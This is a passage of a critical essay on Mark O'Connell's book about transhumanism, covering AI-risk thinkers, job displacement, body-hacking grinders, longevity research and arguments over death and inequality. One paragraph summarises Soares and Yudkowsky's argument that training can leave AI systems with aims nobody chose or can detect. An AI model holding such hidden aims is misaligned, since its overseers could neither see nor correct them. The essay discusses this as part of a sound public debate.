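Like many of the people in the book, Soares both fears the machine and wants it, since it could get him out of his body. O'Connell conceded to The Ringer that it isn't completely irrational to feel both. The hope and the fear both follow from the premise that a machine could solve problems that have defeated everyone for centuries. Such a machine might cure death, but it would also be very dangerous to get wrong.

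Shortly after the book came out in America, Musk launched Neuralink, a company that aims to connect brains to computers. O'Connell told Gaffney that Musk expects AI to make people obsolete and sees merging with it as the only way to avoid this. O'Connell thinks this reasoning makes sense only to someone who already measures human worth by the ability to compute.

O'Connell attended a conference at Google's headquarters that brought together effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and people who want to escape death. Gray says that Musk, Thiel and Bostrom were there. He thinks the effective altruists' style of reasoning influenced Musk and Thiel when they gave money to research on AI risk. He asks why reducing a hypothetical danger to the species is more rational than making living people happier.

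An effective altruist would answer that a one per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, and that those people are also alive now. The arithmetic is right, but the one per cent is invented, and nobody has a reliable way to replace it with a measured figure. Gray's argument would have been stronger if he had attacked that figure.

### Machines and jobs

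O'Connell's own fear was more ordinary. He told The Millions that AI was going to displace huge numbers of workers, in an upheaval much bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and that he saw no politician trying to prevent it. He sees this as a crisis built into capitalism, because owners always want to replace workers with machines. He described himself to Gaffney as "fairly staunchly anti-capitalist".

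Little of this idea is in the book. O'Connell said it was "not front and center in the book, but it's running in the background". It comes up at the Pentagon's robotics contest, where he recalls that the word "robot" comes from a term for forced labour. *Drones and Dreamers* (2018), in the Cleveland Review of Books, highlights his thought that robots take the logic of techno-capitalism to its conclusion, in which owners possess the workforce as well as the factory.

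Near the start of the book, at a meeting in London, a corporate speaker tells O'Connell that machines will make many jobs obsolete, including his. The man then drops a pistachio shell down his own shirt and searches for it. O'Connell includes this detail as what he calls a petty and futile vengeance, and he leaves the man unnamed. The scene is very funny, but it is as close as O'Connell comes to arguing with him. A chapter among warehouse workers or translators would have tested the prediction he did believe, and writing it would have required no computer science.

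### The argument since 2017

Soares has not softened his position. In 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Their argument has shifted from badly worded instructions to the way AI systems are trained. Developers don't write a goal into a modern system but adjust billions of numbers until it behaves as they like. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that this process can leave it with aims that nobody chose and nobody can detect. Chatbots usually grasp what people mean, so the cancer machine now looks like a dated example of how AI would go wrong. Clearer instructions would have saved Midas, but they wouldn't help with a machine that understands its instructions and has different aims.

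Russell's views have also changed. He had told O'Connell that people needed to define exactly what they wanted from the machine. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed nearly the opposite, that machines should be uncertain what people want, which gives them a reason to ask and to let people switch them off. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

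O'Connell's next book, *Notes from an Apocalypse* (2020), is about other ways the world might end. Business Post's *Back to the future* mentions doomsday preppers and billionaires' bunkers among the book's subjects. O'Connell told Gaffney in 2017 that he couldn't really think past climate change when he thought about the future.

O'Connell returned to AI in a column for The Irish Times (2024). He admitted that his transcription software now summarised interviews with startling accuracy and was presumably replacing people who used to be paid for such work, but he thought companies had wildly oversold the technology behind it. Google's new search summaries had just advised people to drink urine for kidney stones and put glue on pizza, and he wrote that, as for intelligence, AI was "still drinking piss and eating glue". That verdict has aged badly, because he was judging by a search feature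 in its first weeks and the models have improved enormously since.

O'Connell is more persuasive on the people. In 2017 he told Literary Hub that valuing humans for their intelligence would end in "an acceptance, even an embrace, of our own obsolescence". Eight years later, his Irish Times article *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) gave an example. The technologist Jaron Lanier had met young AI scientists in Palo Alto who thought it unethical to have human babies, because parents commit themselves to their child rather than to the AI of the future. O'Connell recalls that such ideas seemed eccentric even in Silicon Valley when he was reporting the book.

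His other example is weaker. Musk had just posted that humanity increasingly appeared to be a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the code that starts up a computer, and O'Connell took the comparison as contempt for human beings. But his own chapter quotes Musk using the same image in 2014, when Musk hoped it wasn't true but said it was "unfortunately" becoming more probable. Musk may have stopped minding since then, but the later post doesn't show whether he did.

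Soares had predicted in Berkeley that people would become much more worried after a few more rapid advances, and they have. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post had 169 million views when Osterhout (2026) reproduced it in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. Coxon added that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff sound calmer in the press than in private. Solnit (2026) records in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* that some people still took the post for a publicity stunt.

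Ten days later, O'Connell published *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), a column in The Irish Times. According to its subheading, apocalyptic ideas feed a "viciously recursive AI hype cycle" and serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital". Richard Seymour had made a similar case that week in Jacobin, in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

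Warnings of doom may well help to raise money, but they can still be correct. The money motive poorly explains why Coxon walked out, or why Soares gave up a Google salary and wants AI development to stop. O'Connell had a subtler view in 2017, when he told The Ringer that a true salesman believes absolutely in what he is selling.

His politics could have led him to the opposite view. He believes owners will replace their workers regardless of the harm to society, and such owners are also unlikely to hold back a profitable machine just because it might be dangerous. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes roughly this argument. It treats catastrophic harm from AI as a real possibility and asks why anyone lets ruthless private companies run the risk.

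## Implants, robots and the campaign against death: O'Connell's defence of the mortal body

After the AI researchers, O'Connell meets people who dislike the human body enough to act on it, and he reveals his own views in arguing with them. He thinks that love depends on having a body and that death gives life its meaning. He also treats transhumanism as an exaggerated picture of the present, with its capitalism and its old fear of dying, and has little interest in it as a forecast. He never sets these claims out together, and they need separating because a reader can easily accept his claim about love but reject the one about death.

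### Laughing at robots

In June 2015 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest for robots that could help emergency workers after a disaster. The robots had to get out of a vehicle, open a door, climb stairs and cross rubble, and many toppled over. A giant screen replayed the successes while the Foo Fighters' "My Hero" played. O'Connell told The Millions that this was one of the most enjoyable trips he made for the book. McFarlane, in *Book Review*, points to the military purpose behind the fun, which is to build fighters that nobody can hurt.

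O'Connell decided he had laughed because the robots' falls reflected "the strange sense in which humans were themselves mere machines". In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Clark compares this with the philosopher Henri Bergson's theory that a human body is funny when it reminds us of a machine. This is an odd concession from O'Connell, who spends much of the book resisting the idea that people are machines. But the machine he recognises here is a heavy, jointed object that can fall over at any moment, which Koene's uploaded minds would not be. He can laugh at the robots because they have bodies like his without accepting that his mind is software.

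According to The New Atlantis, the attendant of a prototype household robot at an exhibition beside the contest told O'Connell how difficult it was "to solve the problem of hugging". Roboticists call this sort of difficulty Moravec's paradox. Machines are good at much that adults find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at things a toddler does without thinking. The paradox suggests that people overlook how much of their ability is bodily, which supports O'Connell's defence of the body. But he would be unwise to rely on robots staying clumsy, because in November 2017, months after the book came out, a later version of a robot that several teams had used in the contest did a backflip.

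### "All bodies are the wrong body"

Grindhouse Wetware is a small company outside Pittsburgh run by grinders, people who have electronic devices implanted in their bodies, usually without a doctor. Tim Cannon, its leading figure, had carried a device the size of a mobile phone in his arm, implanted by a body-modification artist. It sent his temperature to a laptop, which turned up the heating when he was cold. O'Connell watched a video of the operation and found it sickening. "Would you not just get up and turn on the heating?" he asked in The Irish Times. Other members have chips that open doors. The grinders regard their implants as a gesture towards the future. Cannon plans to explore the universe for eternity, and he is sure he won't do it in his present body.

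Cannon compares himself to transgender people who feel trapped in the wrong body, but he feels trapped by having a body at all. "All bodies are the wrong body," he says in an exchange quoted by Poole (2017) in *No end in sight*. The comparison is poor, since a transgender person who wants a different body still wants a body. It also conflicts with the grinders' other favourite idea, that a person is just a bag of chemicals, because Cannon would then have no self separate from his body to feel trapped in it.

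O'Connell answered by talking about his son. When he held the boy, he felt the slender bones of his shoulders and the softness of his neck, and his own heart quickened. He told the grinders that his love was largely "a bodily experience, a mammalian phenomenon". Cannon replied that he knew those feelings too, but wasn't attached to any part of his body. He had decided to have no more children, to stop "participating in the problem".

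Cannon's reply isn't enough to make his case. A man who loses an arm still loves his children just as much, and the same may be true if he lost any other single part of his body. But it doesn't follow that he would still love them if he lost every part.

O'Connell's argument also has a gap. The small body he describes will be gone in a few years without any help from technology, and parents go on loving the adult who takes its place. They also love children who have emigrated and whom they mostly talk to by phone. Love can evidently survive much change and distance. Nobody knows whether it could outlast every kind of body, but O'Connell shows that his own love began in the body and that he feels it there, which is a good reason not to give up the body on a guess.

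### Outrunning old age

O'Connell's defence of the body does not require the body to die. If he loves his wife and son as mammals, he has every reason to want their bodies to go on living.

That is what Laura Deming wants. She enrolled at MIT at fourteen to study biology, though Clark's review calls her "Lauren" and describes her as a fourteen-year-old researcher there. By the time O'Connell met her, she was running the Longevity Fund, which invests in research on ageing, with money from Peter Thiel. O'Connell told Henderson that she probably wouldn't call herself a transhumanist. Poole found her one of the most persuasive people in the book, and she is the hardest for O'Connell to answer. Her complaint that her grandmother could no longer play with her comes from the same bodily affection he described to Cannon.

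Aubrey de Grey, an English biomedical gerontologist, makes the case more loudly. He holds that ageing is a curable disease, and his organisation, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, aims to return the body's cells and molecules to their state earlier in adult life. O'Connell told Penguin Random House that de Grey sees any hastening of the cure as preventing "thirty September 11ths a week". "A week" seems to be a slip for "a day", and it understates the argument, because ageing kills about 90,000 people every day, thirty times the roughly 3,000 who died on 11 September 2001.

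De Grey popularised the idea of longevity escape velocity, which The New Republic's *Only Human* describes as his most mainstream contribution. It is the point at which life expectancy rises by more than one year for each year that passes. Suppose a woman can expect to live another 30 years. Each year she lives uses up one of them. If medicine adds 1.1 years each year, she has 30.1 left after one year, 31 after ten and 40 after a hundred. If medicine adds only 0.9, she loses a tenth of a year every year and runs out after 300 years.

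Even if progress fell short of the target, at 0.9 she would still live ten times as long as she expected. But actual progress has been far slower. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel calculated in 2002 that life expectancy at birth in the longest-lived countries had risen by about a quarter of a year per year since 1840. At that rate, her 30 years would become 40. Even 40 is too hopeful, because much of the historical gain came from saving infants, which doesn't help a woman in her fifties.

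Longevity escape velocity would not make anyone immortal. O'Connell told Vice that transhumanists dislike the word because a bus could still hit you tomorrow. If accidents and violence were the only causes of death, and they killed one person in a thousand each year, people would live about a thousand years on average, and a little over a third would reach that age. De Grey likes to say that the first person who will live to 1,000 is already alive.

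### The argument on the bus

In the autumn of 2015 O'Connell joined Zoltan Istvan, the presidential candidate who promised to defeat death, on his Immortality Bus, a camper van about forty feet long, made to look like a coffin. Roen Horn, the young man travelling with them, ran the Eternal Life Fan Club and lived with his parents. He avoided alcohol and sex and ate so little that The Ringer's interviewer worried about his health. Horn's life is a better argument against the fear of death than anything O'Connell says on the bus, because he had given up so much of it to live longer. He later became a vocal supporter of Donald Trump, who he had come to believe would deliver eternal life.

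O'Connell asked Istvan whether life had meaning because it ended. He suggested that life is "so intensely beautiful and terrifying and strange" because people are here briefly and can be gone at any moment. Transhumanists call the view that death is acceptable or gives life meaning "deathism".

O'Connell's defence of mortality is more tentative than some readers have taken it to be. The review carried by Michigan Public (2017) credits him with the view that fallibility, the body and the threat of death make us human, but he put this to Istvan as a question. He also told an interviewer in Next Big Idea Club's *Would You Become a Computer If It Meant You Could Live Forever?* that the transhumanists were so extreme that they pushed him into conservative positions, such as defending death, and that he found himself saying, "Maybe that's the source of all meaning."

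At other times O'Connell sides with the transhumanists. "It's bullshit that we have to die," he told The Millions. In a passage of the book reprinted by Mockingbird, he calls the fact that we will die animal deaths "an inadmissible reality" and asks why anyone should accept it. He could hold both views without contradicting himself, as people can hate a deadline and still do their best work because of it. But he doesn't explain how mortality benefits us, and his argument needs that explanation.

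If brevity made life meaningful, shorter lives ought to mean more, and nobody thinks this of a child who dies at six. Poole remarks that someone about to be murdered on video by an Isis fanatic may not embrace the idea that death gives life its value. A deathist can answer that life needs an end at some point and that murder brings it too soon. But de Grey's thousand years would meet that requirement as well as eighty. People who lived that long could still die at any moment, which is half of what O'Connell said made life beautiful. He would have to argue that a thousand years is too long, but his book omits the problem of how to fill such a life.

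The philosopher Bernard Williams took up that problem in his essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973). It discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has drunk an elixir and been 42 for three hundred years. She is bored and cold, and in the end she refuses another dose. Williams thinks death is usually an evil, because it cuts off desires that give people a reason to go on living. But he argues that an endless life would go wrong in one of two ways. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could matter to a woman like her will eventually have happened. If it changes enough to keep her interested, she has little reason to care about the person she will become.

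O'Connell needed Williams's argument, since it would let him call death bullshit and still turn down immortality. Its weakness is that it assumes pleasures wear out. The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that people can return to music, food and sex indefinitely if they leave enough time in between. In any case, Williams was writing about endless life, so his argument doesn't justify refusing an extra fifty years.

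Nick Bostrom gave the opposing case in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005). A dragon eats thousands of people every day. Nobody can hurt it, so the kingdom organises trains to deliver the victims, and wise men argue that being eaten is natural and gives life its dignity. A small boy interrupts a public meeting to shout that the dragon is bad and that he wants his granny back. When engineers build a missile that kills the dragon, the king is ashamed that the kingdom didn't start work on it sooner.

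The fable is unfair in one way, because killing the dragon changes nothing else, whereas an end to ageing would disrupt families, careers and politics. But it works very well as an attack on deathism. People often praise what they can't avoid, and no one in the kingdom would want a new dragon to give their lives meaning again. O'Connell's defence of death looks rather like the wise men's speeches, though he is partly aware of the resemblance.

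Near the end of the book, O'Connell has a cancer scare that involves a colonoscopy and a biopsy and leaves him afraid of dying. Dillon describes him during the colonoscopy, happily drugged and watching on a screen as technology invades his body. The scare proves minor and doesn't change his mind about death. He admitted to The Irish Times that he still had the view of a man in his mid-thirties, and that his father, a 73-year-old pharmacist, thought a few extra years would be nice.

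O'Connell's account of his biopsy is good and honest, but it weakens his defence of the mortal body. He wanted medicine to postpone his death, and de Grey wants the same thing on a larger scale. There may be a relevant difference between curing a tumour at 35 and curing old age at 85, but O'Connell doesn't say what it is.

### Feelings and reasons

Gray complained in the New Statesman that O'Connell, like many of the people he interviews, acts as though reporting his feelings were enough to justify his beliefs. Gray writes that O'Connell says he is not a transhumanist but never gives his reasons or offers a view of his own.

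This criticism is fair about death, but O'Connell does have an argument against the idea that people are machines, in a passage The New Atlantis quotes. He writes that every technology is eventually replaced by a device that does its job better. If people are technologies, they too can be "versioned out by more powerful machines", and they will have no grounds for complaint. So anyone who thinks human beings are valuable for their own sake should hesitate to describe them as devices.

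The argument works against people who value humans for their intelligence or output, as many transhumanists do. It doesn't apply to someone who believes only that the body and brain run on physical causes, because a mechanism needn't be a tool with a job that a better machine could take over. O'Connell tends to use "machine" for both mechanisms and tools, which makes his opponents look colder than some of them are.

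Gray is also a little quick to dismiss feelings, because what people love is part of the evidence about whether a life without a body would be worth living. But Cannon and O'Connell report opposite feelings about having a body, and O'Connell gives no method for deciding between them. Most readers will side with O'Connell because they already felt as he does.

### Who would get the extra years?

O'Connell worries about the fairness of a treatment that only the rich could buy. According to McFarlane, the transhumanists assured him that it would reach everyone else as it became popular and cheaper. Some medicines do become cheaper. A year of HIV drugs cost around $10,000 in 2000 and about $100 some fifteen years later. But the price fell because campaigners and generic manufacturers forced it down, and millions of people died in the meantime.

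Thiel's bolder answer, which the Dublin Review of Books quotes without naming him, is that the most extreme inequality is probably the one "between people who are alive and people who are dead". This is true, but it strengthens the objection, because a treatment that kept only billionaires alive would then create the worst inequality there has ever been. The New Republic also reports Bill Gates's complaint that it was egocentric for rich people to fund longer lives for themselves while malaria and tuberculosis were still killing others. Both points are reasons for someone other than Thiel to have a say in who gets the results of research on ageing, though neither shows that the research is wrong.

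In 2015 Los Angeles agreed to spend about $1.3 billion over thirty years making its pavements accessible. Istvan proposed putting such money into robotic exoskeletons so that wheelchair users could walk. O'Connell writes that Istvan, whose philosophy was that everyone with a human body is disabled, seemed genuinely not to understand why disabled people took offence at being told that they, rather than the streets, needed fixing.

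O'Connell told The Millions that the proposal had "a weird blinkered rationalism to it", but its practical reasoning was also poor. A ramp works as soon as it is built and also helps people with prams or bad knees, while no exoskeleton existed that could replace a wheelchair on an ordinary street. And if everyone counts as disabled, the word no longer distinguishes the person who can't get up the kerb. These are not objections to exoskeletons themselves. Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist who also appears in the book, demonstrated one controlled by brain activity at the 2014 World Cup. He wants it to help paraplegics move and has no ambition to upload their minds.

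Istvan has since run for governor of California as a Libertarian and for president as a Republican, and in 2025 he announced that he would run for governor again as a Democrat. Bryan Johnson, a technology entrepreneur who appears in the book as a collaborator of Koene's, has become much more famous. He has reportedly spent about $2 million a year trying to slow his ageing, and he leads a movement called Don't Die. In 2023 he received transfusions of plasma from his seventeen-year-old son, then stopped because he could detect no benefit.

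### A picture of the present

O'Connell's remaining claim is about what transhumanism represents. He told Henderson that he sees it as what the novelist J. G. Ballard called an extreme metaphor, in this case for the fear of death and for where capitalism seems to be going. He compared it to a funhouse mirror, which enlarges and distorts what is already there. Johnson fits this claim very closely, since he both measures his organs and sells supplements.

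O'Connell told Next Big Idea Club that he often wishes he had more computational power, and that for a while he took a "smart drug" made from artichoke extract and forskolin. He was fairly convinced that it made him more efficient, though it was probably a placebo. His own case supports his claim better than any billionaire's, because he is an ordinary writer with no wish to live forever, yet he already judges himself as a machine that produces too little.

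The part of the argument about capitalism is less secure. The Pittsburgh grinders had little money and came out of the punk scene. Long before Silicon Valley, the Russian cosmists, followers of the nineteenth-century thinker Nikolai Fedorov, hoped that science would raise the dead. Gray recounts that a group of Bolshevik intellectuals took up the belief that science could conquer death, and that it influenced the decision to preserve Lenin's corpse, first by freezing and, when that failed, by embalming. These revolutionary communists wanted to abolish death as keenly as Thiel does. Capitalism may explain who pays for the project now and why it sounds like a sales pitch, but the wish is older and appears under very different systems. O'Connell told Henderson that he wrote a whole section on the cosmists and cut it, partly because it broke up the flow and partly because Gray had already covered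 them so well. Unfortunately, the cut removed the best evidence against reading transhumanism as a product of the market.

Treating transhumanism as a reflection of present-day culture also lets O'Connell avoid asking whether it could work. De Grey means his project literally, and if one of his treatments worked, patients would care very little what it said about the culture. O'Connell ends the book without saying whether any of it will happen. He writes that he has seen the present, and that "the present is strange enough to be getting along with". He was less careful in interviews, telling Vice that the most likely outcome was that Thiel and "a bunch of mega-rich assholes" would live forever.
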